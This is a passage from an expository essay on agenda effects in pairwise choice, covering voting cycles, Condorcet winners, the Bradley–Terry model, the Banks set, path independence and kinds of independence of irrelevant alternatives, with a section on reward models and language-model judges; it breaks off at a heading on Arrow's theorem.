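# Agenda effects when a choice among many options is broken into pairwise comparisons

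## Pairwise choice, cycles and the meaning of an agenda

Committees, sports leagues and computer systems often choose among several options by comparing them two at a time. The final choice can depend on the order of the comparisons, even if nobody changes their mind. The smallest example has three voters and three options. Voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C. Voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B.

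Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A, and the results form a cycle. A chair could put two of the options to a vote, drop the loser, and put the winner against the remaining option. The chair can do this in three ways, depending on which option is left for the second vote.

| First vote | Survivor | Second vote | Final choice |
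|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

Each time, the option that enters last wins. If the voters vote according to their rankings, a chair who knows those rankings can get any of the three outcomes by putting it last. The cycle arises even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that such a cycle requires three distinct majorities, and that no voter belongs to all three.

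### The basic terms

An *agenda* specifies which options are compared with each other, in what order, and what happens to the losers. An *agenda effect* is a change in the final choice or ranking caused by changing the agenda while the options and the judges' dispositions stay the same.

Students of parliaments use a narrower definition, which Miller takes from Farquharson's work of 1969. An agenda divides the set of possible outcomes into two subsets, then divides each of those again, until only single outcomes remain. This forms a tree in which each fork is a vote. The two subsets at a fork may overlap, which explains the table above. When the chair puts A against B first, the voters are choosing between "A or C" and "B or C". C is in both subsets, so the first vote cannot eliminate it.

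The *majority relation* shows which option in each pair more voters prefer. The examples here all assume an odd number of voters with strict rankings, which rules out ties. A *cycle* is a set of pairwise results that runs in a circle, as above. A *Condorcet winner*, named after the eighteenth-century French philosopher, is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote.

A Condorcet winner need not be anyone's first choice. One of Miller's examples amounts to adding a compromise option D in second place on all three ballots, which then read A, D, B, C; B, D, C, A; and C, D, A, B. A, B and C still form a cycle, but D beats each of them by two votes to one. The chair can no longer influence the result, because D wins whenever it enters and wins every later vote. A cycle lets the order of votes affect the result only when it is at the top of the majority relation, which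 is why the theorems on voting order depend on the *top cycle*, the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it.

### Four plans and what they cost

The procedure in the table is the *linear plan*. Duncan Black, who began the formal study of committee voting in the 1940s, called it ordinary committee procedure. One member moves a motion, another moves an amendment, the committee votes between them, and the winner faces the next proposal. Each vote removes one option, so N options take N − 1 votes.

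Like a linear plan, a *knockout* removes losers and takes N − 1 comparisons, but it spreads them over a bracket. Boutilier (2011), in *CSC 2534 Lecture Slides*, describes it as a balanced tree of pairwise contests whose last survivor wins. In a 16-place bracket, every option needs four wins to be chosen, whereas in a linear plan with 16 options, the first to enter needs 15 and the last needs only one.

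In a *round robin*, each of the N entrants meets every other once, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. The *Swiss system*, used in chess, pairs entrants with similar records over a fixed number of rounds and eliminates nobody. With R rounds and an even number of entrants, it takes R × N/2 comparisons.

| Plan | Comparisons for N options | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | N − 1 | 15 | 63 |
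| Knockout | N − 1 | 15 | 63 |
| Swiss, R rounds | R × N/2 | 32 (4 rounds) | 192 (6 rounds) |
| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 120 | 2,016 |

The plans that need few votes leave most pairs unexamined. A knockout among 64 options tests one pair in 32. Miller notes that voting under the linear plan can never reveal a cycle. In the opening example, a committee that sees A beat B and then C beat A has no reason to suspect a cycle, since both results fit the ranking C, A, B. Only a vote between B and C would have revealed it.

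A round robin reveals the cycle because it compares every pair. If the answer for each pair stays the same, the order of the comparisons no longer matters. But A, B and C win once each, so someone still has to supply a rule for turning the results into a choice.

### Why split a choice into pairs

Committees compare options in pairs partly because proposals arrive one at a time during the debate. Pairwise choice is also easier for voters than ranking all the options. Miller remarks that many voters would struggle to rank every candidate meaningfully.

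People also seem to be better at comparing than at scoring, so they evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, with 100 workers to a task. Some workers supplied numbers, while others saw the same items in pairs and said which had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numerical answers into orderings so that they could count errors in the same way for both groups. When workers judged how much of a box a circle filled, they got the order wrong 18% of the time through numbers and 6% of the time through direct comparison. For distances between cities, the rates were 46% and 17%. Direct comparison was faster and had the lower error rate in all seven tasks, though the error rates were close (31% against 29%) for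 rating advertising taglines, where there is no right answer and "error" means disagreement among workers.

But a comparison yields one bit of information, while a score out of 100 can yield much more, so Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only where their noise is low enough to make up for the difference. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people agreed almost perfectly when they compared captions and less when they rated them directly. Close pairs are harder to judge, and agreement fell slightly when both captions belonged to the same image, where most pairs were nearly equal in quality.

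Comparing every pair also takes many judgments. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) puts the number on the order of N² for N items and describes a way to reduce it. An annotator sees four items and picks the best and the worst, which settles five of the six pairs among them. About 2N such sets of four give reliable scores, so 1,000 items need some 2,000 sets instead of 499,500 pairs. Any such reduction requires somebody to decide which items appear together, and that decision is already a kind of agenda.

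### From wins to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Real comparisons are rarely as steady as the three voters. The stronger chess player sometimes loses. The standard way to allow for this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every option a positive strength and sets

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b),

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Most applications work with the logarithm of the strength, called the score. With r for the score, the formula becomes P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores.

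Let A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1. A then beats B with probability 4/6, or 67%. B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 4/5, or 80%. The odds multiply along the chain, so odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C give odds of 4 to 1 for A over C.

These three options have a clear order of merit, but a single round of comparisons can still produce a cycle. The chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or 4/45. The chance of the opposite cycle, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, is 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, also 4/45. So about 18% of such rounds contain a cycle produced by chance alone. Hamilton and colleagues show that under the model both directions of a cycle are equally likely for any three options, and that requiring this property of every trio implies the model.

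That gives a test for separating chance cycles from real ones. If a randomly drawn voter settles each pair in the three-voter example, the cycle from A to B to C and back to A occurs with probability 8/27, and its reverse with probability 1/27. No set of Bradley–Terry strengths can reproduce this difference, because A would have to be stronger than B, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A. Fitting the model to all three voters' votes on every pair gives the three options the same score, which hides the cycle.

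### Where pairwise data enter AI systems

A *reward model* is a model trained on preference data to score outputs, and its scores are then used to train another model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method. An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. The developers take a language model, change its last stage so that it produces a single number for a prompt and an answer, and train it to give the chosen answer a higher number than the rejected one. The training penalty is −ln P, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.22 if the scores imply an 80% chance for the chosen answer, and 1.61 if they imply 20%. The pairs are used only in this training, and afterwards the reward model scores each answer on its own. Annotators sometimes rank more than two answers. For InstructGPT,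 a forerunner of ChatGPT, they ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into 6 to 36 pairs. No answer is eliminated, so the role of the agenda is played by the *comparison plan*, which sets which pairs the annotators compare and how often. The choice of pairs also matters because, as Lambert cautions, the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the one it was compared with.

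A *language-model judge* is a language model asked to say which of two outputs is better. It receives a question, two answers and instructions on what to value, and returns a verdict for one answer or a tie. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes this pairwise judging from pointwise judging, which assesses outputs one at a time, and listwise judging, which assesses several together. Developers use pairwise verdicts to evaluate models and, in place of human preferences, to train them. Because each verdict covers only two outputs, anyone who wants the best of ten answers or a ranking of fifty models also needs a plan for the comparisons, and can choose any of the four in the table.

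### Three sources of agenda effects

Cycles cause agenda effects even when voters' answers never change. If the three voters were asked again tomorrow, every pair would come out the same and the order of voting would still decide the winner, so polling them more often would not help. A single judge's choices can also form a cycle. For example, someone who compares flats by price, size and location, and always takes the flat that is better on two of the three, is in effect taking a majority vote among three criteria.

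Noise in single comparisons produces an agenda effect even without a cycle. Suppose A, B and C again have strengths 4, 2 and 1 and the linear plan is used. If A enters first or second, it has to beat both B and C, and its chance of winning is 2/3 × 4/5, or 53%. If A enters last, it meets only the winner of B against C, and its chance rises to 71%. A is the best option under either agenda, but entering last gives it fewer comparisons to lose by chance. Repetition does help here, because if the judges decide each pair by the majority of many trials, upsets become rare and the gap between the agendas closes.

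This noise has been measured in language-model judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) put 29 pairs of answers to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on at least eight pairs, but on another eight it went against its own majority more than 20% of the time. Yagubyan estimated that a majority vote needs 11 trials, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50. Both models are small and now old, and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of nearly equal quality, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges or lopsided pairs. Still, a judge can be far from random overall and close to random on particular pairs, and a bracket among good answers will contain many close pairs.

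The remaining source is that the winner can depend on which options are on the list. Suppose, in an example from Miller, that 60 voters prefer Left to Right and 40 prefer Right to Left, so Left wins. Right's party then enters a second candidate, Right-2, whom every voter places directly below Right. No voter has changed their mind about Left and Right, there is no cycle, and the votes contain no noise. But if the election is decided by *Borda score*, an option's average rate of winning against all the others on the list, the result changes. Left gets 60% of the votes against each rival, so its average is 60%. Right gets 40% against Left and 100% against Right-2, so it averages 70% and wins the election.

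Dependence on the list of candidates belongs with agenda effects, even though adding a candidate changes the options as well as the comparison plan. One reason is that the person who draws up the comparisons usually draws up the list too. Another is that a plan can make Right look stronger in much the same way without adding anyone, by comparing Right often with Right-2 and rarely with Left. Seeing C may also change how a judge views A and B, which is a separate mechanism with the same outward result. Several conditions are called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and they rule out different versions of this dependence.

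*Position bias*, which is distinct from all of these, is a judge's tendency to favour the output shown first, or second, within one comparison. It can occur with two options, whereas the order of comparisons can matter only with three or more. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 pairs. For GPT-4.1-mini the count was 17, which chance could easily produce. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so part of the 13.6% may be position bias rather than run-to-run noise.

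The effect of the order of entry is easy to confuse with the effect of the order within each pair. Suppose a program runs a linear plan and always prints the surviving answer first and the challenger second. If the judge favours whichever answer comes first, early entrants will do better than they should, and the result will look like an effect of the order of entry. An experimenter can remove this bias by showing every pair in both orders and counting both verdicts before changing the bracket.

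## Theorems on voting in a fixed order

Without noise or position bias, each pair of options gives the same result whenever it comes to a vote. If the list of options also stays fixed, any agenda effect must come from the majority relation, and theorists have proved how large the effect can be. Like the earlier examples, their theorems usually assume an odd number of voters with strict rankings.

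McGarvey proved in 1953 that every pattern of pairwise majority results is possible, and Miller explains the proof. For each pair in which option X is to beat option Y, the proof uses two voters who both prefer X to Y but hold opposite views on every other pair. Their votes cancel on those other pairs, so any majority relation can be built one pair at a time. An extra voter makes the total odd and cannot overturn a margin of two.

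### Sincere voters under the linear plan

A *sincere* voter votes for the option they prefer in each pair, without considering later votes. If everyone votes this way under the linear plan, a Condorcet winner wins whatever the order of the options, since it wins the vote in which it enters and every later one.

If there is no Condorcet winner, the final choice still comes from the top cycle. The first member of the top cycle to enter the voting beats any outsider it meets and can lose only to another member, so from then on the surviving option always belongs to the top cycle. Miller points out that the result therefore depends only on the order of the top cycle's members, wherever the chair puts the outsiders.

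The chair can make any member of the top cycle win by choosing the right order. The proof starts from a result that Osborne (2025), in *Sequential pairwise voting*, credits to Camion. If the top cycle has more than one member, all its members can be arranged in a single ring in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose the largest such ring leaves out some members. If a missing option loses to one member of the ring and beats the next, it fits between them. Otherwise, each missing option either beats the whole ring or loses to all of it. Both kinds must exist, and some option of the losing kind must beat one of the winning kind, because every member of the top cycle can reach every other through a chain of wins. Those two options then fit together between any two neighbors in the ring. In both cases the ring can be made larger, which contradicts the assumption that it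 was the largest.

To make X win, the chair lists the ring starting from X, then has the committee vote on the outsiders first and then the ring in reverse of that order. Each option from the ring beats the survivor of the earlier votes, so X wins because it enters last.

Entering late generally helps an option, as it did in the three-voter cycle. Neither of the first two members of the top cycle to enter can win, because it would have to beat all the other members. That would make it a Condorcet winner, and there is none when the top cycle has several members. But entering last does not guarantee victory, as the next example shows.

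### A winner that everyone likes less than another option

Three voters rank four options as follows: A, B, C, D for voter 1; B, C, D, A for voter 2; and C, D, A, B for voter 3. The committee votes on B against C, then on the winner against A, and then on the winner of that vote against D.

| Vote | Voters on each side | Survivor |
|---|---|---|
| B against C | 1 and 2 for B; 3 for C | B |
| B against A | 2 for B; 1 and 3 for A | A |
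| A against D | 1 for A; 2 and 3 for D | D |

D wins, although the majority decides each vote and all three voters prefer C to D. The committee never votes between C and D, because C has already lost to B when D enters. If the committee votes on A against B first and then brings in C and D in that order, C wins, even though D still enters last.

The problem gets worse with more options. Osborne gives a version, taken from Moulin, with three voters and any number of options, all in the top cycle. With ten options, all three voters prefer one particular option to seven of the others, yet each of those seven wins under some order.

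### The McKelvey–Schofield theorem

In many decisions the options form a continuous space. A council that sets spending on roads and on schools, for example, is choosing a point in two dimensions. In 1976 McKelvey proved a theorem about majority voting in such spaces, assuming that each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) summarize the result in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*: the top cycle contains either only the Condorcet winner or every policy in the space. They credit Plott with showing that the second case is the normal one. With an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner exists only if the ideal points balance in a special way around one voter's ideal point. Schofield extended McKelvey's theorem in 1978 to smooth preferences that need not depend on distance.

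If voters are sincere and the top cycle is the whole space, some sequence of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. Suppose three councillors have the ideal budgets shown below, in millions for roads and for schools. The table gives the distance from each ideal to four budgets.

| Budget (roads, schools) | Voter 1, ideal (20, 20) | Voter 2, ideal (30, 20) | Voter 3, ideal (20, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
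| Start: (23, 23) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| (26, 26) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| (26, 15) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| (15, 15) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

Each budget beats the one above it by two votes to one, because it is closer to the ideals of two of the three councillors. After three votes, the council has a budget that every councillor likes less than the one they started with.

People often call this the chaos theorem, though Dutta and colleagues note that scholars dispute both the nickname and the theorem's lesson. McKelvey and Schofield proved that such sequences exist, but not that anyone in a real assembly would find one, be free to propose each step, and get the steps to a vote before somebody moved to stop. In the example, any councillor could propose going back to (23, 23), and the motion would pass unanimously. The theorem also assumes that voters never look ahead, and it does not apply to a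 single dimension. If the councillors were setting only one figure and each preferred amounts nearer their own ideal, the median ideal would be a Condorcet winner.

### Voters who look ahead

Committee members often know what the next vote will be and can guess how it will go. If everyone in the earlier four-option example knows everyone else's ranking, and the order of votes is the same, one can solve the agenda by *backward induction*, which means starting from the last vote and working back.

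In the last vote, B and C would each beat D, but A would lose to D. So if A wins the second vote, the final choice is D. A second vote between B and A is therefore effectively a choice between B and D, and B wins it with the support of voters 1 and 2. If C had won the first vote instead, the second would effectively be a choice between C and D, and everyone would support C. So the first vote is a true choice between B and C, and B wins it and becomes the final choice instead of D.

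Only voter 1 votes differently. In the second vote they support B over their favourite, A, because A would then lose to D, which they like least.

Theorists call this *sophisticated voting*. Under Osborne's definition, each voter must do as well as possible at every stage given what the others will do, and nobody may use a strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Without the second condition, almost any outcome would qualify, because if all three voters supported D at every stage, none could change the result alone.

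When voters look ahead, a Condorcet winner still wins under any agenda made up of two-way votes, including trees much more complicated than the linear plan. McKelvey and Niemi proved in 1978 that the final choice always belongs to the top cycle. Every option appears at the end of some branch, so a member of the top cycle is in some last vote. A member wins that vote, because only members can beat members. The same argument applies one vote earlier, to the choice between that winner and the outcome of the other branch, and so on back to the first vote.

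### Amendment and successive procedures

Legislatures use two main formats. The *amendment procedure* follows the linear plan. Under the *successive procedure*, members vote on whether to adopt each option in turn. The first option to get a majority wins, and if members reject all but one, the remaining option wins. Textbooks associate the amendment procedure with Britain's former colonies in North America and the successive procedure with much of Europe and Latin America, although Osborne notes that some scholars question this division.

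Under the successive procedure, D can win even when voters look ahead and every voter prefers C to D. Suppose the legislature votes on D first, then A, then B, and C is the outcome if all three fail. If the vote reached B, members would adopt it, since a majority prefers B to C. Rejecting A would thus lead to B, so members would adopt A, which a majority prefers to B. Rejecting D would therefore lead to A, so voters 2 and 3, who prefer D to A, adopt D in the first vote.

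This is the same chain of comparisons as in the sincere committee's votes, run in reverse. The voters now make the comparisons in their heads, first B against C, then the winner against A, then that winner against D. Dutta and colleagues point out that looking ahead under the successive procedure always gives the same result as sincere voting under the linear plan in the opposite order. The chair can therefore again get any member of the top cycle, a result Miller first proved in 1977.

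Sincere voting favours options that enter late, but if voters look ahead, moving an option earlier never hurts it under either procedure. The last option then wins only if it is a Condorcet winner, because at every earlier stage a majority must prefer it to the option on offer.

### The Banks set

The amendment procedure gives the chair less power over voters who look ahead. Shepsle and Weingast found a short way to calculate its result. Their method keeps the last option in the order, then works backward, keeping each earlier option only if it beats every option already kept. The option kept last wins. For the order B, C, A, D, the method keeps D, skips A because it loses to D, keeps C because it beats D, and keeps B because it beats both C and D, so B wins, as before.

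Jeffrey Banks used this structure in 1985 to identify every possible winner. In *Cycle avoiding trajectories*, Miller, Grofman and Feld describe the construction from the bottom up. It starts with any option, adds one that beats it, then one that beats both, and continues until no option beats everything in the chain. The last option in the chain belongs to the *Banks set*. If voters look ahead, the chair can use the amendment procedure to get any member of this set, but no other option.

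In the four-option example, the Banks set is A, B and C. A heads a chain with B below it, and no option beats both. D beats only A, so the longest chain it can head is D above A, and C beats both of those. Everyone prefers C to D, so whenever a majority prefers D to some option, the same people prefer C to it. C can therefore extend any chain headed by D. The same reasoning excludes from the Banks set every option that everyone ranks below some other option. In Osborne's ten-option example, the top cycle contains all ten options and the Banks set only three.

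The chair's power also depends on whether the status quo has a fixed place. Suppose the status quo must enter first, the chair may choose which other options to add and in what order, and voters look ahead. Shepsle and Weingast showed that the chair can then get any option that beats the status quo, or that beats another option that does, but no others. In the budget example, the chair therefore cannot get (15, 15). Everyone prefers the starting budget to (15, 15), so any budget that beats the starting budget also beats (15, 15). If the councillors looked ahead through all four budgets in the sequence, they would settle on (26, 26).

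### How much the procedure matters

Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, assumed that voters look ahead and compared the two procedures under every possible quota. The quota is the number of votes an option needs to beat one that comes later in the order. If the earlier option falls short, the later one wins. For any set of rankings and any quota, a chair can get every outcome through the successive procedure that the amendment procedure allows, and sometimes others. Yet both procedures are safe from manipulation in exactly the same cases. For every order to give the same result, one option must reach the quota against each of the others, and none of them can reach it against that option.

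A low quota makes it easier for an option to reach the quota against its rivals, but also easier for the rivals to reach it against that option. Simple majority balances these effects best, so it protects the largest number of possible sets of rankings from manipulation. When manipulation is possible, however, no quota is always best. Barberà and Gerber found cases in which a quota below half gives the chair the fewest outcomes to choose from.

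The three-voter cycle shows why raising the quota may not reduce the chair's control over the outcome. No pair of options in the cycle produces a unanimous vote, so if an earlier option needs all three votes to beat a later one, the last option on the list always wins. The chair can put any of the three last. If one vote is enough, the first option always wins, so the chair can still decide the winner by choosing which option goes first.

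Actual legislatures do not follow either textbook format exactly. Horan, in *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, gives the example of two incompatible amendments in the US Congress. Members vote on the first amendment alone and consider the second only if the first fails, as under the successive procedure. They then vote between the resulting bill and the status quo, as under the amendment procedure. The Swiss parliament votes first on the rival proposals that are most alike.

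Horan studied a broad class that covers these cases, called *simple agendas*. In a simple agenda, the next vote depends only on which options are still available, and once voters begin to decide among some options, they finish before any of the others can be eliminated. If voters look ahead on a simple agenda, removing an option that loses to every other cannot change the result, and the winning option still wins if a voter moves it up their ranking.

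Some agendas lack the second guarantee. Osborne reproduces an example of Moulin's in which voter 1 ranks the options B, A, C, D; voter 2 ranks them C, D, B, A; and voter 3 ranks them D, A, C, B. The members first choose whether to take the options in the order A, B, C, D or in the reverse order, and then follow the successive procedure. A wins. If voter 1 comes to prefer A to B and nothing else changes, the winner is D, voter 1's last choice. The agenda is not simple, because the opening vote affects which question comes next without removing any options.

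Even simple agendas treat options unequally. Horan proved that the amendment procedure always includes one option that can win only as a Condorcet winner, and the successive procedure always includes two. Some inequality is unavoidable because no agenda of two-way votes can treat more than two options alike. A legislature can only choose which options to disadvantage, for instance by reserving the last place for the status quo.

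### When members write the agenda

The results so far assume that the chair alone controls the agenda. Dutta and colleagues asked what happens if any member can add any option before voting begins. They treated an agenda as final only if no member would gain by adding to it, given what others might then add.

One of their examples uses the three-voter cycle with sincere voters. A is the status quo, and members vote on proposals in the reverse of the order they were made, so A always enters last. If C is the only proposal, it beats A. But voter 1, who ranks the options A, B, C, can add B. B then beats C, and A beats B, so the status quo survives. Anyone who foresees this has nothing to gain by proposing C. If the chair could close the list right after C was proposed, C would win.

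When voters also look ahead during the voting, the possible outcomes under the amendment procedure all lie in the Banks set, or in a part of it if the status quo has a fixed place. This restriction can be severe. Dutta and colleagues analyzed Ferejohn, Fiorina and McKelvey's model of spending on local projects, in which three legislators each want a project for their own district. The projects differ in price, and the districts share all costs equally. There are eight possible packages, from no projects to all three. If each legislator would rather build everything than nothing, all eight packages are in the top cycle, but the only equilibrium outcome is to build the two cheapest projects.

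The result is this precise largely because the status quo, building nothing, enters the voting last. A package with only one project would lose to it, because two legislators would be paying for something they do not want. Only the four packages with at least two projects can win the final vote, and the one with the two cheapest projects beats the other three. The legislators can foresee this. If the chair could introduce the status quo earlier, more packages could win.

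The results are less clear-cut when members plan the agenda carefully but vote sincerely. Equilibrium can still exclude some options in the top cycle, and in one example with five such options it excludes one that everyone likes less than two of the others. But Dutta and colleagues also constructed a case where an option survives even though everyone likes another one more. Any option in the top cycle can be an equilibrium outcome so long as no other option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Their reply to the chaos theorem is therefore strongest for bodies whose members can both add proposals freely and look ahead when they vote, and it does little to answer the theorem where one person controls the list.

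### Strategic voting with poor information

Backward induction requires voters to know how every later vote would go. Lehtinen (2014), in *Strategic Voting and the Degree of Path-Dependence*, examined voting when voters have to guess, in which case even a Condorcet winner can lose.

In one of his examples, two voters value B at 1, A at 0.9 and C at 0. A third values A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0. B beats both rivals by two votes to one. The committee votes between A and B, then between the winner and C. All three voters believe that B has a 70% chance of beating C and A has a 90% chance. For the first two voters, sending A forward is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and sending B forward is worth 0.7. They vote for A to reduce the risk that C wins, and A goes on to win. B would win if it entered last, so the order matters even though there is no cycle.

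To find out how common this is, Lehtinen simulated 1,000 elections for each combination of settings, each with 201 voters under the amendment procedure. The program drew the voters' utilities at random, with every ranking equally likely, and gave each voter a noisy signal of how the others felt. Lehtinen then ran each election under every order and compared sincere voters with voters who maximized their expected utility.

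He measured the *degree of path dependence* by squaring the share of orders in which each option wins, adding the squares, and subtracting the total from 1. If the same option wins in every order, the measure is 0. In the three-voter cycle with sincere voters, each option wins in exactly one third of the orders, so the measure is 1 − 3 × (1/3)², or about 0.67.

With four and with six options, strategic voting increased path dependence on average, because most elections had a Condorcet winner (69.9% of those with six options). In these elections, path dependence is exactly 0 under sincere voting, so strategic voting can only increase it. In elections without a Condorcet winner, strategic voting reduced path dependence, because votes tended to concentrate on the option with the highest total utility. Across all elections, that option won more often under strategic voting than under sincere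 voting, so greater path dependence did not mean worse outcomes by this standard.

The balance between these two effects depends on how often cycles occur, and random rankings are a poor way to estimate that frequency for any particular assembly. Lehtinen's voters also never revised their beliefs after seeing the result of an earlier vote, a simplification he made partly to save computing time. Members of a small committee would learn from each vote. Still, his three-voter example shows that a Condorcet winner is certain to win under any order the chair chooses only if voters are sincere or well informed.

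In one setting, voters need no information about each other. Suppose the options lie along a scale, such as low, medium and high funding, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Suppose every vote divides the remaining scale at a single point, so voters might choose first between "low" and "medium or high", but never between "medium" and "low or high". Osborne presents a proof by Kleiner and Moldovanu that each voter can then support the side containing the option they like best, and that nobody gains by doing otherwise if the rest do the same. The side with the median voter's favourite gets a majority every time, so the Condorcet winner wins. The amendment procedure does not divide the scale in this way, since its first vote may offer a choice between "low or high" and "medium or high".

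## Theorems on a single chooser: path independence and three kinds of IIA

If a person ranks the options from best to worst and always takes the best one on offer, the order of comparisons doesn't affect their final choice, because their favourite wins every comparison it enters. But people also use rules of thumb, draw up shortlists and choose partly at random, and some of these methods are as sensitive to the agenda as a committee vote when majority preferences form a cycle.

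### Path independence

Plott (1973) studied a formal version of immunity to the agenda. Let C(S) stand for whatever a person chooses from a list S, which may be one option or a shortlist. The person's choices are *path independent* if, for any two lists S and T,

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

On the left side of the equation, the person chooses from both lists combined. On the right side, they choose from each list separately and then choose again among the winners. Applying the equation repeatedly extends it to every plan that splits the options into smaller and smaller groups, including knockouts and the linear plan.

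Vannucci (2022) notes in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation* that choosing the best option under a transitive ranking is path independent. The best option overall is also the best in its own group, and in the final choice it is compared only with options that rank below it.

A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine is not path independent. If the bottles cost 10, 20, 30 and 40, the diner orders the one at 20. Suppose the waiter instead offers the bottles at 10 and 20, then those at 30 and 40, and finally the two bottles chosen. The diner chooses 20 from the first pair, 40 from the second, and 40 from the final pair. If the waiter first offers the bottles at 20, 30 and 40, the diner chooses 30, and then chooses it over the bottle at 10.

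Amartya Sen distinguished two ways that choices from different lists can be consistent. Under *contraction consistency*, a person who chooses X from a list still chooses X when other options are removed. Under *expansion consistency*, a person who chooses X from each of two lists also chooses X from the two combined. The diner violates contraction consistency, because removing the bottle at 10 makes them switch from the bottle at 20 to the one at 30.

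Path independence implies contraction consistency. Suppose a person chooses X from a long list, and S is a shorter list that contains X. Split the long list into S and everything else. Path independence requires X to survive the first round, so the person must choose X from S.

For someone who always picks exactly one option, contraction consistency is also sufficient, because it forces the choices to follow a ranking. Suppose this person picks A over B and B over C. They cannot pick B from all three, since contraction consistency would then require them to pick B over A. They cannot pick C either, since they would then have to pick C over B. So they pick A, and contraction consistency then requires them to pick A over C. Their pairwise choices are transitive, and they pick the highest-ranked option from any list.

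Path independence is less restrictive when the chooser can keep a shortlist. Suppose a couple always shortlist the cheapest flat and the largest one. Their rule is path independent, since the cheapest and largest flats overall are also the cheapest and largest in any smaller group that contains them. But it violates expansion consistency. If flat A is small and cheap, C is large and expensive, and B is in between in size and price, B makes the shortlist against A alone and against C alone, but not against both. No single ranking of the flats produces this pattern. *Path independent choice and the ranking of opportunity sets* (Ryan 2014) makes the general point that path-independent choices need not come from a preference order. The order of viewings doesn't affect the couple's shortlist as long as they can keep two flats. If an agent makes them drop one flat from every pair, they need a way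 to break ties, and the order can matter again.

When a chooser may shortlist more than one option, contraction and expansion consistency together do not guarantee path independence. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but cannot choose between A and C, and keeps every option that no other option on the list beats. From all three, they keep only A. If they first compare A with B, they discard B, and they then keep both A and C because only B beats C.

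### Three conditions with one name

Contraction consistency is one of three conditions that different authors call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA.

| Condition | What changes | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's IIA | Voters' opinions of other options | The group's ranking of A and B |
| Contraction consistency | Other options leave the list | The choice of A, if A was chosen before |
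| Luce's constant ratio | Other options join or leave the list | The odds of choosing A rather than B |

Arrow's IIA applies to rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. It requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each individual ranks those two. Borda scores, which can be expressed as an option's average share of the vote against each rival, violate it. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% against each rival, so its score is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so it comes first with 70%. If the two voters switch to B, A, C, A's score rises to 80% and A overtakes B, even though the options are the same and no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B.

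Arrow contributed to the later confusion. To illustrate his condition, he described an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings. The death shortens the list of candidates, whereas his condition keeps the list fixed and lets the voters' opinions change. Blin (1976) credits Plott and Hansson with noticing the mismatch and suggests that "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a more accurate name.

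The constant-ratio rule, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, is about choices that are partly random. Every option has a positive weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the list. With weights of 2, 1 and 1 for A, B and C, the chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. Removing C raises the chances to 67% for A and 33% for B, but the odds of A over B stay at 2 to 1. For lists of two, this is the Bradley–Terry model, so developers who fit a reward model to pairwise data in the usual way also rely on the rule.

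A rule can satisfy one of these conditions and violate another. Pairwise majority voting satisfies Arrow's requirement, because the result for A and B depends only on the votes between them. But in the three-voter cycle, any choice from the full list violates contraction consistency. If the committee chooses A, for instance, A loses to C once B is removed.

Now suppose a committee computes Borda scores once for all possible options, keeps the resulting ranking, and always chooses the highest-ranked option still available. Its choices satisfy contraction consistency because they follow a fixed ranking, but the ranking violates Arrow's IIA, as the five-voter example showed.

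The constant-ratio rule is separate from both. Suppose half of car buyers like a Buick best, and the other half like Hondas best but divide evenly between two versions of the same model. Each buyer follows a ranking and so satisfies contraction consistency. But if Honda withdraws one version, the buyers who preferred it switch to the other, and the odds of a Buick over the remaining Honda fall from 2:1 to 1:1. Conversely, a person who follows the constant-ratio rule may pick B from a list of three today and A over B tomorrow, which violates contraction consistency.

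### Arrow's theorem

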